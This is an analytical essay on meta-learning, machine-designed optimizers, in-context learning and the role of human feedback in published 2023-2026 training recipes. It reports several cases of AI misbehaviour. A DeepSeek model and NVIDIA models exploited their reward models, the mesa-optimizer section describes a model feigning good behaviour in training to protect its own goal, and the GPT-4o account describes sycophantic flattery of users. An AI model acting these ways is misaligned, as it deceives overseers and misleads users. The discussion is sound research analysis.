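That conclusion may be a little too strong. Order usually matters in text, so a language model could be Bayesian over a much wider range of sources than coins and still fail a test designed for data whose order doesn't matter. Ordinary text makes this hard to check, because nobody knows the correct Bayesian answer there. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) observes that earlier work on natural language therefore cannot distinguish Bayesian computation from learned heuristics.

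For meta-learning to last, it hardly matters whether the inner procedure is exactly Bayesian. GPT-3 performed better with worked examples in its prompt, whatever rule it was using. Training on prediction favours any improvement in learning from context, even a crude one, and a general AI system will almost certainly have a memory and train on varied sequences. It is therefore very plausible that meta-learning will arise as a by-product of training. This argument gives less support to deliberate meta-learning, and may even count against it, since developers have little reason to add an objective for something ordinary training already produces. They would still have a reason when ordinary data contains too few examples of the kind of learning they want.

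### The case for letting machines design the rules

The argument from prediction does not give engineers a training rule they can reuse elsewhere. Supporters of machine-designed rules often start from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. He argues that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge.

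Many chess researchers tried to encode what people understand about the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, though learning from self-play was more important than it had been in chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. According to Sutton, building in human knowledge always helps in the short run, but progress based on it levels off. He concludes that researchers should build in only "the meta-methods" that can find and capture the world's complexity.

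However, people have to supply those meta-methods, and human designers created both kinds that Sutton names, search and learning. His essay doesn't say that machines should write the learning rules too. AI researcher Jeff Clune took that step the same year in *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), which contrasts two routes to general AI. On the "manual" route, researchers discover the necessary components one by one and then face the enormous job of combining dozens or hundreds of them, many of which will interact in unexpected ways. On the other route, researchers build an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, that learns as much of this as possible by itself.

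An AI-GA has three pillars: automatic search for network architectures, meta-learning of the learning algorithms, and automatic generation of environments and training data. Clune considers the third the hardest and least studied. He includes it because a fixed environment limits what an agent can learn; self-play at Go, for example, will never produce an agent that can drive or write poetry.

Clune's main evidence is also historical. Researchers first tried to program computer vision by hand. They then designed features such as edge detectors and let a machine learn how to combine them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power for the machine to learn the whole system. By 2019 automatic searches had found architectures that beat human designs on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition that human experts had worked on intensively. Clune expects learned methods to replace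 hand-designed learning algorithms in the same way. He adds that Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm, has already produced general intelligence in the human mind.

Evolution shows that this can happen, but not that people can get enough computation to do it. Clune himself says it took "unfathomable amounts of computation". He thinks, with high uncertainty, that the AI-GA route is more likely to reach general AI first, but he expects the manual route to produce better systems in the near to middle term.

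The history of computer vision is a weaker precedent than it seems, because hand-designed training rules also produce better results with scale. An edge detector has a built-in assumption about what matters in an image, and more computing power cannot correct that assumption if it is wrong. An optimizer such as Adam has almost no built-in assumptions about images or language, and its results usually improve with a larger network and more data. By Sutton's standard, Adam therefore resembles the methods that succeeded much more than the ones they replaced. To replace Adam, a machine-designed rule has to do better than Adam would with the same extra computing power.

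A network may also learn the components on Clune's list without any change to its training rule. The list includes planning and causal reasoning, which Clune thinks meta-learning could produce. But a large network trained in the ordinary way might acquire them in its activations, just as it acquires in-context learning. Learned parts would then continue to replace hand-designed ones, while engineers still used an optimizer that people wrote.

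A further objection is that a rule fitted to one set of tasks is not guaranteed to work on others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about in-context learning, where a learned algorithm is useful only relative to a population of tasks. Suppose a model trains only on coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time, in equal numbers. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the 80% coin is 256 times as likely as the 20% coin, and the model correctly predicts heads with probability 0.80. If the coin is instead fair, chance alone will soon put heads or tails ahead by four or more, and the model will become almost certain that the coin is one of the two kinds it trained on. More tosses don't help, because the possibilities it learned don't include a fair coin.

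Trained networks sometimes go wrong in this way. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which transformers followed the Bayesian rule on the families of functions they had trained on, and on mixtures of those families, but departed from it on other functions. An explicit update rule could have the same fault. If a search found the rule by training small image classifiers, the rule may exploit something peculiar to them.

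Human-made rules have no guarantee either, but engineers have tried the popular ones on many different tasks. Machine-made rules can earn the same kind of trust if people test them as widely. Clune proposes generating a wide range of training environments automatically, which shifts the difficulty to choosing an objective for the generator. He says that rewarding general intelligence directly would fail at the start, just as selecting bacteria for their IQ test scores would never produce intelligent life. Ortega and colleagues say they know of no adequate formal language for describing the structure of tasks, which makes it hard to tell in advance whether a set of tasks is broad enough.

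### When a search pays for itself

Even a rule that works everywhere may cost more to find than it saves. Suppose that the search costs $C$, an ordinary training run costs $T$, and the new rule saves a fraction $s$ of that cost. After $n$ runs the saving is $nsT$, so the search pays for itself when

$$n > \frac{C}{sT}$$

If the search takes as much compute as ten training runs and the rule saves 20% of each run, then $C = 10T$ and $s = 0.2$, and the developer needs more than 50 runs to save compute overall. Researchers train small models often enough to reach that number easily, but a company may train only a few of the largest models before it changes the design or somebody finds a better rule.

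The saving $s$ has to be net of the computing that the learned optimizer uses at every step. It also has to be measured against the best human-designed rule available when the run takes place, which may have improved during the search.

The condition is much easier to meet when the search uses small runs and its results transfer to large ones. If a small run uses a thousandth of the compute of a large one, and the search tries 100 candidate rules with one run each, then $C$ is $0.1T$. If the winner still saves 20% at full size, the threshold is half a run, so the search recovers its compute on the first large model. If the saving shrinks to 2%, the threshold rises to five runs, and if it disappears, no number of runs is enough. The whole case therefore depends on transfer, which theory does not guarantee.

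If a laboratory publishes its rule, the $n$ in the formula includes everyone's training runs, so even an expensive search could benefit the field as a whole, though the laboratory that paid for it might still lose money. The formula leaves out rules that improve what a system can learn instead of making the same training cheaper. Clune hopes for such gains, including networks that can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, and a developer might pay almost any price for an ability that the old rule could never produce.

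The same arithmetic helps to explain why the outer loop is worthwhile for in-context learning, where each use of the learned procedure is a session with a user, not a training run. An outer loop that cost as much as 100 million sessions and made each session 20% cheaper would recover its cost after 500 million sessions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes training as a single cost that developers spread over billions of sessions, and no training rule is used nearly that often.

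### What a context can hold

In-context learning might be all the meta-learning that a general AI system needs, if it takes little compute and emerges without explicit training. People who take this view point out that an employee often needs six months to become really useful, and suggest that a model could keep six months of experience in its context. Patel doubts that this will be enough, because attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks back at earlier tokens, uses a great deal of memory.

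His example is Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its weights can therefore hold about 0.075 bits per training token:

$$\frac{70 \times 10^9 \times 16}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.075 \text{ bits}$$

This is far below the 3 bits per token that Ord estimated for GPT-4, because Llama 3 70B has far fewer parameters and was trained on more text. When Llama 3 70B processes a token in its context, it stores 320 kilobytes, or about 2.6 million bits, in the KV cache. That is about 35 million times as many bits as its weights hold per token of training text.

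At that rate, a context of about 430,000 tokens takes up as much memory as the model itself. Patel estimates that an hour of video is around a million tokens. If a system watched video of six months of office work, at 40 hours a week, the cache would exceed 300 terabytes. A written record would be much smaller, but each user would need a separate one.

The ratio exaggerates the difference between in-context learning and training because it compares amounts of storage rather than knowledge. A token carries only about 16 bits, so nearly all of the 2.6 million bits are intermediate results that the model stores so that it doesn't have to compute them again from the text. This leaves a lot of room for compression. Patel lists some existing methods, including sparse attention, which looks back at only some of the earlier tokens, and methods that compact the cache. He does not think that the architecture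 is the fundamental obstacle.

Models also have to work well with longer contexts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that performance may fall when developers train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones. The Bayesian argument doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to sequences of the lengths used in training. Developers can train on longer sequences, but this costs more.

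Some tasks can't be taught through the context, however long it is. Genewein and colleagues pretrained small networks on coins of every possible bias. With the right prompt, such a network could predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time as well as possible. But no prompt made it a good predictor of a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the right prediction for that task is 0.80, but the network's own rule gives 0.67. Adding invented tosses to the prompt only concentrates the network's estimate around a single bias, when the task requires two. Even prompts made of arbitrary vectors, which no real text could produce, did not overcome the limit, but changing the weights did.

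It is unclear how much this matters for a large model, because its training text covers so much that few tasks are likely to be fundamentally new to it. But a system that works for years will probably encounter some tasks that are, and it will also accumulate more experience than it can usefully keep in context. Both are reasons to expect some learning in the weights.

Weight updates have the opposite weakness, since they need far more data than one session provides. Patel mentions a model in the code editor Cursor that keeps learning from its users, but it learns only which edits people accept, and it learns this from more than 400 million requests a day. One proposed solution is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the model with a long session in its context and the student is the same model without that session. Training moves the student towards the teacher's predictions,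 so that what the model learned in the session ends up in its weights.

In this proposal, everything the weights acquire comes from in-context learning. If the proposal works, the inner loop will matter more to the system, even though it is no longer enough alone. The proposal would count as deliberate meta-learning only if developers also trained the model to learn well within a session.

### Learned procedures with goals of their own

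The remaining objection is about safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) considers what happens if training produces a mesa-optimizer, a model that is itself an optimizer. Such a model searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training selected the model because it did well on the developers' objective, but its internal objective may be different.

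Their example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and nobody could tell which during training because both lead to the same behaviour. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may skilfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

Hubinger and colleagues think that varied tasks make mesa-optimizers more likely. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Let $P$ be the optimisation available in training and $N$ the number of situations that each need a different response. The model does $x$ bits of search in each situation, and producing a model that can do so uses up $f(x)$ bits of training. The best choice is then

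$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

Suppose that each bit of search inside the model takes 100 bits of training. Spread across 10 situations, those 100 bits could instead improve the model's fixed responses by 10 bits each, which is more than the one bit gained from search. Across 10,000 situations, they would improve each fixed response by only 0.01 bits, so search is better. A general AI system would face an enormous number of situations, which favors search. However, the paper calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and the model's limited computing time also limits how much it can search.

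The most worrying case is a model that behaves well in training to protect its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues say such a model must care about what happens after its weights next change, understand that training is selecting it for a different objective, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually. They describe their work as "still only speculative", and wrote in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. They thought meta-learning with recurrent networks came closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other research at the time.

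Not every learned procedure raises this concern. The coin predictor, for example, can learn from experience just by keeping count, without searching through options or pursuing a goal. The objection also has little bearing on explicit machine-designed update rules. Hubinger and colleagues treat systems that tune gradient descent as a different form of learned optimisation and set them aside.

The danger of mesa-optimizers might lead developers to give up meta-learning. Hubinger and colleagues consider ways of avoiding mesa-optimizers altogether, which may be better than trying to align them if developers can do so reliably. One suggestion is to train many narrow systems on restricted tasks, which together would offer the abilities of a general one. Developers who did this would give up the varied training from which in-context learning arises.

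The argument does not support a forecast that meta-learning will fall out of use, though. It gives no reason to think that inner search makes a system perform worse, and the toy model implies that it makes a general system perform better. Dropping deliberate meta-learning would not remove the danger either, because the same pressure exists in any sufficiently varied training. The argument does support caution, such as testing systems in conditions unlike those in training and developing ways to find out what a learned procedure is optimizing for. Ortega and colleagues raise a related concern, that designers cannot easily control what a model learns when meta-learning arises unintentionally. Deliberate meta-learning gives designers somewhat more control, because they at least choose the tasks.

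## Human feedback in the published recipes of deployed models

Most public knowledge of training recipes comes from companies that release their models' weights, because they often also publish a technical report. Companies that only sell access, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, disclose much less. In theory, RLHF should survive more easily as part of other methods than in its original three-step form. The published recipes mostly fit that expectation, and developers were already breaking up the three steps in 2024.

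### From Llama 2 to DeepSeek-R1

Nathan Lambert, who writes the RLHF Book, and Finbarr Timbers worked together on post-training at the non-profit research institute Ai2. They review the best-known recipes in the Interconnects podcast episode *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, which has written notes. The recipe for Meta's Llama 2 (2023) stayed close to InstructGPT's. Meta ran the cycle several times, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and in each round it used rejection sampling before PPO. In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to a prompt and learns to imitate the ones that score best.

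With Llama 3 (2024), Meta dropped PPO. People still compared answers, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices, but used it only to pick answers for Llama 3 to imitate. Meta also trained Llama 3 directly on the comparisons using direct preference optimization (DPO), which involves no reinforcement learning.

DPO comes from the RLHF objective itself. If a model $\pi$ maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from a starting model $\pi_0$, the best possible $\pi$ is known exactly:

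$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Rearranged, this makes the reward equal to $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, where only the gap between two rewards matters, so the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_0(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_0(B \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

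Developers can then adjust the model's own weights to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model has made $A$ about 150 times more likely than it was at the start, and $B$ about 150 times less likely. The logarithms are then about 5 and −5, so the gap is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the formula predicts that people choose $A$ 73% of the time. Over a 200-token answer, a factor of 150 is a change of only about 2.5% per token.

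Llama 3 therefore fails the strict test for RLHF, since it was not trained with reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, but human comparisons still shaped it. It may not have been typical, because Interconnects describes the closed recipes of 2024 as having many stages of RLHF.

Ai2's Tülu 3 went further a few months later. Ai2 trained it first to imitate example answers, then on preferences through DPO, and finally through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reinforcement learning used no preference-based reward. Most of the preferences used for DPO came from OpenAI's GPT-4o acting as a judge, and few came directly from humans. Any human influence on GPT-4o's judgements came mostly through its own training.

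In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek built its recipe for DeepSeek-R1 around verifiable rewards. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), an earlier version trained purely by reinforcement learning, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek first trained R1 to imitate readable examples, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning. Next it used rejection sampling to make new examples for imitation, and it ended with a second run of reinforcement learning.

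DeepSeek later explained in *Nature* that this last run took 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because the model began to exploit them if trained on them for longer. The reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another DeepSeek model, V3, chose between the answers in each pair. R1's last stage therefore closely resembled RLHF, except that an AI model supplied the preferences.

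Lambert thinks developers have moved on from almost every piece of the InstructGPT recipe in four years. He thinks they probably still use some human preference data but guesses that synthetic data now has a much bigger role. DPO has also faded from the leading recipes. According to Timbers, most developers now include preferences in the reward during reinforcement learning instead, in one respect a return to the older design.

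Despite the decline, NVIDIA kept RLHF as a separate stage in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), after reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. For the larger Nemotron 3 Super, it ran three rounds of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, then one on software engineering, and then RLHF. Timbers says NVIDIA saw "pretty massive gains" from the RLHF stage, and suspects that some of the movement away from preference training follows fashion more than careful experiments. If he is right, a recipe's popularity is only weak evidence that it works best.

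### How specialists become one model

By 2025 developers wanted a single model to be good at mathematics, programming, web search, conversation and more. When they trained a model for all of these together, improving one skill often made another worse. The Chinese company Xiaomi calls this a see-saw effect in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and proposes multi-teacher on-policy distillation as a remedy.

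Xiaomi starts with one model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating millions of example answers. It trains separate copies of this model by reinforcement learning, each in one domain, such as coding, search, mathematics or safety. These copies serve as teachers in the last stage, which trains a single student. The student writes its own answers to prompts from every domain. For each answer, the teacher for that domain computes the probability it would have given each token.

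For token $y_t$ in answer to prompt $x$, the training signal is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha \hat{A}_{\text{outcome}}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student. The second term is optional. It measures how well the whole answer did on an ordinary reward, such as passing a software test, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

Suppose the student is choosing between "therefore" and "however" and gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher would give them 0.9 and 0.1. If the student writes "therefore", the signal is $\log(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.59, and training makes that word more likely. If it writes "however", the signal is $\log(0.1/0.5)$, or −1.61, and training makes that word less likely. The average signal is −0.51, which is minus the KL divergence between student and teacher. Once the student's probabilities match the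 teacher's, the signal is zero and nothing changes.

The student therefore gets a correction for every token instead of one reward for the whole answer, so distillation needs fewer generated answers. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA generates 16 answers per prompt for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards but one for distillation, because it found no benefit from more.

The example also shows that the estimate is noisy, since any single sample gives either 0.59 or −1.61, while the average is −0.51. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek deals with this by comparing the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not only the one that the student wrote. Storing all those probabilities for more than ten teachers and over 100,000 possible tokens would take too much space, so DeepSeek stores each teacher's final internal state and recomputes the probabilities when it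 needs them. *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses a less demanding compromise to merge four specialists, tracking each teacher's 32 most likely tokens and lumping the rest together.

Merging works better for some abilities than for others. NVIDIA merged more than ten teachers into Nemotron 3 Ultra in two rounds, training some new teachers from the merged model in between. On several tests it published the student's score before merging, the specialist's score and the student's score at the end:

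| Test | Student before | Specialist | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| GDPval (professional tasks) | 28.9 | 49.5 | 46.7 |
| OmniScience (avoiding invented answers) | 46.3 | 87.0 | 78.7 |
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 60.3 | 63.3 | 63.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 |

The student outperformed its specialist teacher on command-line work and long conversations, but closed only 17% of the gap on expert questions. NVIDIA attributes this to the student learning only from text it has written, so a teacher can help it choose between actions it already sometimes takes. The reasoning teacher had learned from a large set of solutions the student had never seen, and the student rarely wrote anything where that knowledge made a difference.

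A related problem arose when a teacher and the student had been trained on different examples. The student's answers could then differ so much from the teacher's training data that the teacher's probabilities were a poor guide for training the student. NVIDIA briefly trained the student to imitate some of the teacher's examples before distillation, which raised the student's final GDPval score from 35.3 to 46.7. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also reports that some test scores peak within a few steps of distillation and then decline, so developers have to choose when to stop.

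Merging specialists into one student can lower performance on tasks that depend on taste. Xiaomi's student matched or beat its best teacher on most tests, but its score for creative writing on Arena-Hard fell from 90.1 to 86.2. No specialist had outscored the student on creative writing, so the best available teacher was an earlier copy of the student. Its score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts rose from 50.0 to 54.1, so merging did not worsen all open-ended answers.

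Lambert and Timbers think the method also spread for organisational reasons. Separate teams can each build a specialist in parallel, whereas in a single large training run they must coordinate every change. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples of merging specialists. The method is not universal, though. Interconnects finds no mention of it in the recipe for Kimi K2.5, and describes Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 as closer to DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft trained three specialists by reinforcement learning, trained one model to imitate their written solutions, and then ran reinforcement learning again.

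If the teacher chat model was trained on human comparisons, those comparisons also shape the student, which learns from the teacher's token probabilities. Preference training seems well suited to this kind of transfer because much of it teaches a model to choose among answers it could already write.

### Human preferences in the recipes of 2026

It is harder to establish whether human comparisons trained a given teacher. Xiaomi checks MiMo-V2-Flash's mathematics and code with programs and an AI judge. For helpfulness and safety, it uses a rubric reward: "an advanced LLM judge" scores each answer against detailed criteria and a reference answer. Xiaomi mentions no human comparisons in describing these rewards, but it also doesn't identify the judge or say who wrote the rubrics. If the judge is a commercial chatbot, it was probably trained on human preferences at some point.

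For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek has stopped using the kind of reward model InstructGPT used, which needs a lot of human labelling. DeepSeek V4 instead uses a generative reward model, which reasons about each answer using a rubric before scoring it. The same network writes and scores the answers, and reinforcement learning improves both abilities together. DeepSeek claims that this gives better results with only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

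That phrase leaves the main question open, because the annotations could be comparisons, ratings or written criteria. If they are comparisons, a small amount of human preference data still trains the judge, and RLHF remains part of another method. Ratings or written criteria would not meet that definition. DeepSeek does not publish the number of annotations or an experiment without them. It also offers no test of its claim that the scoring is robust, and a model that grades its own work could easily miss the same errors it makes when answering.

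Nemotron 3 Ultra keeps the most of traditional RLHF. Its chat teacher went through several rounds of it, and NVIDIA added RLHF data when training the instruction-following and factuality teacher to keep that teacher from overfitting to narrow tasks. NVIDIA also reports over-optimisation in its training, with models becoming more prone to exploit a reward model as they grow more capable, especially if the reward model is smaller. NVIDIA responded by building a larger reward model from Ultra and training it on more data.

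This reward model reads a conversation and two candidate answers, then scores and ranks the answers. Developers can give it written principles to judge by. After each round of RLHF, they look for weaknesses in the chat teacher and collect prompts that target them. They can also change the principles without retraining the reward model, whereas InstructGPT's design would have required new labels if the standard for a good answer changed.

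NVIDIA trains the reward model itself with verifiable rewards, checking its scores and rankings against known ones. The account of the chat teacher doesn't say who or what supplied the known scores and rankings. They may well include people's choices, since NVIDIA has released several sets of human-labelled preferences under the name HelpSteer. If people did supply them, the reward model is being checked against human preferences, even though the task looks automatic.

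Preferences can also pass from one company's models to another's. For Ultra's chat examples, NVIDIA took prompts from real conversations with chatbots, had GLM-5, a Chinese model, write several replies to each, and used an earlier reward model to pick the best. Ultra's other training examples include solutions by models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and OpenAI. Any preferences that shaped those models may have left some trace in Ultra. NVIDIA would need its competitors' training records to prove that human comparisons had no influence on a model like this.

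Later versions continue the practice. NVIDIA calls one of Nemotron 3.5 Super's teacher models "alignment (RLHF)" and assigned it 20% of the prompts in one distillation stage and 30% in another. The smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had no such distillation stage.

A training stage called RLHF may not have involved people. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), on a model by the South Korean company Naver, describes a stage of "multimodal reinforcement learning from human feedback" for qualities such as harmlessness and creativity. The preferences came from human evaluators or judge models, and Naver doesn't give the proportions. An outline without a preference stage doesn't rule out the use of preferences either. Interconnects' outline of MAI-Thinking-1 has no such stage, but it is only four steps long, and Microsoft could have used preferences within any of the reinforcement learning runs.

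The 2026 recipes suggest that human comparisons are no longer the main source of reward for the leading open models. Most of the reward for reasoning and programming is verifiable, and AI judges provide much of the reward for other tasks. None of these reports establishes that a developer could remove human preferences entirely, because none traces the origins of its judges and teachers.

### What Anthropic discloses

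Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, mainly about safety testing. According to the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the training methods included human feedback, training for chosen character traits, and Constitutional AI, which is Anthropic's form of AI feedback and uses a list of written principles called the constitution. Workers hired through outside platforms helped by choosing between answers, according to the same card, so people were still supplying comparisons at that point.

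The card for Claude Opus 4.5, six months later, listed reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback. The change from a constitution to AI feedback may be only in the wording, because both descriptions could fit exactly the same training. Each is a sentence or two long and gives no quantities. A future card that left out human feedback would be equally hard to interpret.

EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to summarise their training data on a standard form. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), dated 23 July, does this for Claude Opus 5. It lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, and says that both include "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". This is good evidence that preferences were used directly in training one of the strongest models of mid-2026.

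The form has no field for whether people or an AI judge produced the preference data, so it doesn't show that people made the judgements. Anthropic discloses elsewhere in the summary that it used synthetic data from its own unreleased models, but doesn't say what for.

According to another part of the form, Anthropic may train on conversations and coding sessions when users report feedback, for instance with a thumbs-up button, or otherwise agree to share their data. It may also use data from employees who work with internal versions of its models. Neither source has to include a comparison between two answers. A person can judge a single answer by praising it or reporting a bug, and an employee's working session can show what the model did and how the employee responded. Training on these records isn't RLHF by the strict definition, although a developer could turn them into preference pairs.

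### Shares of compute

Few figures exist on how much compute developers spend on human feedback, which makes it hard to judge its importance that way. DeepSeek reported about 147,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero and the making of training examples. Pretraining the underlying V3 model took about 2.66 million GPU-hours, so turning V3 into a reasoning model took roughly 5.5% as much compute. These are DeepSeek's own numbers, and they leave out failed experiments. The R1 figure also covers all of the model's reinforcement learning, so the preference-based part took less.

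Closed companies keep secret how they divide their compute. Lambert says that he used to press them for this information and found it among the hardest things to get, because it reveals where a company expects progress or feels weak. A stage's share also depends on whether the total includes the compute used to answer users. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, estimates that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's compute goes to answering users, so a stage that takes a tenth of training compute might take only a twentieth of the total.

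Even exact compute figures would not measure how much feedback affects behaviour. The compute used in reinforcement learning depends heavily on the length of the answers. Suppose a developer trains on equal numbers of 500-token chat replies, scored by preference, and 50,000-token solutions to hard problems, scored by an automatic check. If compute rises in proportion to length, the chat replies take about 1% of it, yet they provide half of the rewards and may account for most of what users notice about the model's manner. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning also used little compute, and labellers still strongly preferred the result.

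Much of the expense of human feedback is also missing from compute figures, because it goes on wages. Distillation hides it further, since a teacher that took months of labelling to train takes no more compute to run than any other teacher of the same size. The 20 and 30% shares of prompts for Nemotron 3.5 Super's RLHF teacher are a similarly unreliable measure of the feedback's effect. The signal is zero where the student already agrees with that teacher, so a large share of prompts could change very little. To measure the effect, a developer has to train the same model with and without the feedback and compare the results.

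### Feedback from people using the product

An incident at OpenAI in 2025 suggests how a small change in feedback can affect a model's behaviour. On 25 April the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

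OpenAI said it had made several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from user ratings gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the ratings count half as much as the main reward, the honest answer scores higher, 1.1 to 1.0. If they count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.4 to 1.2. Changing only the weight on the ratings reverses which answer training favors.

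OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. The results of its standard tests looked good, and a small number of users in trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a launch specifically measured sycophancy. The user trials had the same flaw as the reward, because both treated people's immediate approval as a measure of quality.

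OpenAI changed several things at once, so the evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would provide. It still counts against the idea that human feedback had become a formality by 2025, and against replacing careful comparisons with whatever reactions a product can collect most easily. OpenAI blamed the balance between rewards, not human feedback itself, and did not announce that it would give up either kind of feedback.

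Reactions from users work better when what they measure is close to what the developer wants. Cursor, whose model learns from the edits that programmers accept, explained its reward in 2025 with an example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

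so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor reported that a model trained with reinforcement learning of this sort made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher rate of acceptance.

Cursor's system uses human feedback and reinforcement learning but skips the middle step of RLHF, the learned reward model. It also needs no labellers, because each programmer's response serves directly as a reward. A programmer can usually tell at once whether a short edit is right, which limits how much the model can gain from flattery. The same approach would be riskier for advice on health or money, where someone can be pleased with an answer for months before it turns out to be wrong.

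Patel imagines a much longer version of this for the end of 2027. An AI system would work alongside someone for a week, and the person would then give it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the developer would distil what the system had learned into the model's weights. The person's rating would contain almost no information about how to do the job, but it would determine which experience the model keeps. Developers would have to make sure that pleasant but mediocre work did not earn the same thumbs up as good work.

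## Meta-learning and machine-designed parts in deployed systems

Published training recipes show less about meta-learning than about human feedback, because a model can learn from its context even if nobody planned for it. Machine-designed parts are easier to trace, because researchers usually publish the search that found them and developers of open models name the parts they adopt.

### Learning within a session

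Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 in terms of meta-learning for a practical reason. In 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of examples. People often need only a short instruction or a couple of examples, and the researchers hoped that a large enough text predictor would need no more than that. Earlier results had been poor; GPT-3's predecessor, used this way, scored 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

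GPT-3's context held 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples of a task. Larger models in the GPT-3 family often gained more from these examples than smaller ones did, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the larger models were perhaps better meta-learners. Even the largest struggled on some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

In current products, instructions, documents and the results of the model's own actions have largely replaced worked examples. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, starts a session by reading a file in which programmers describe their project and its conventions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example of how much a model can find out for itself. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one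 setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says the work would normally take two to three days.

Claude got its general debugging skill from training, but it learned the facts of this incident during the session, as each test result entered the context and affected what it tried next. It is hard to imagine these products without in-context learning, because a developer would have to retrain the model for every customer's documents and every unfamiliar program. Controlled experiments are better than products for testing whether the model learns a new task in such a session or applies a familiar procedure to new facts.

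Developers who train for this ability on purpose are harder to find. The published recipes for Llama 3, Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1 have no stage called meta-learning. Google came closer with its Flan models. *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung, Hou et al., 2022) fine-tuned models on about 1,800 tasks, and some prompts included worked examples before the case the model had to answer. On those prompts, the training error measures how well the model does after seeing the examples, which is the outer objective of meta-learning. Processing the examples in context takes the place of the inner loop.

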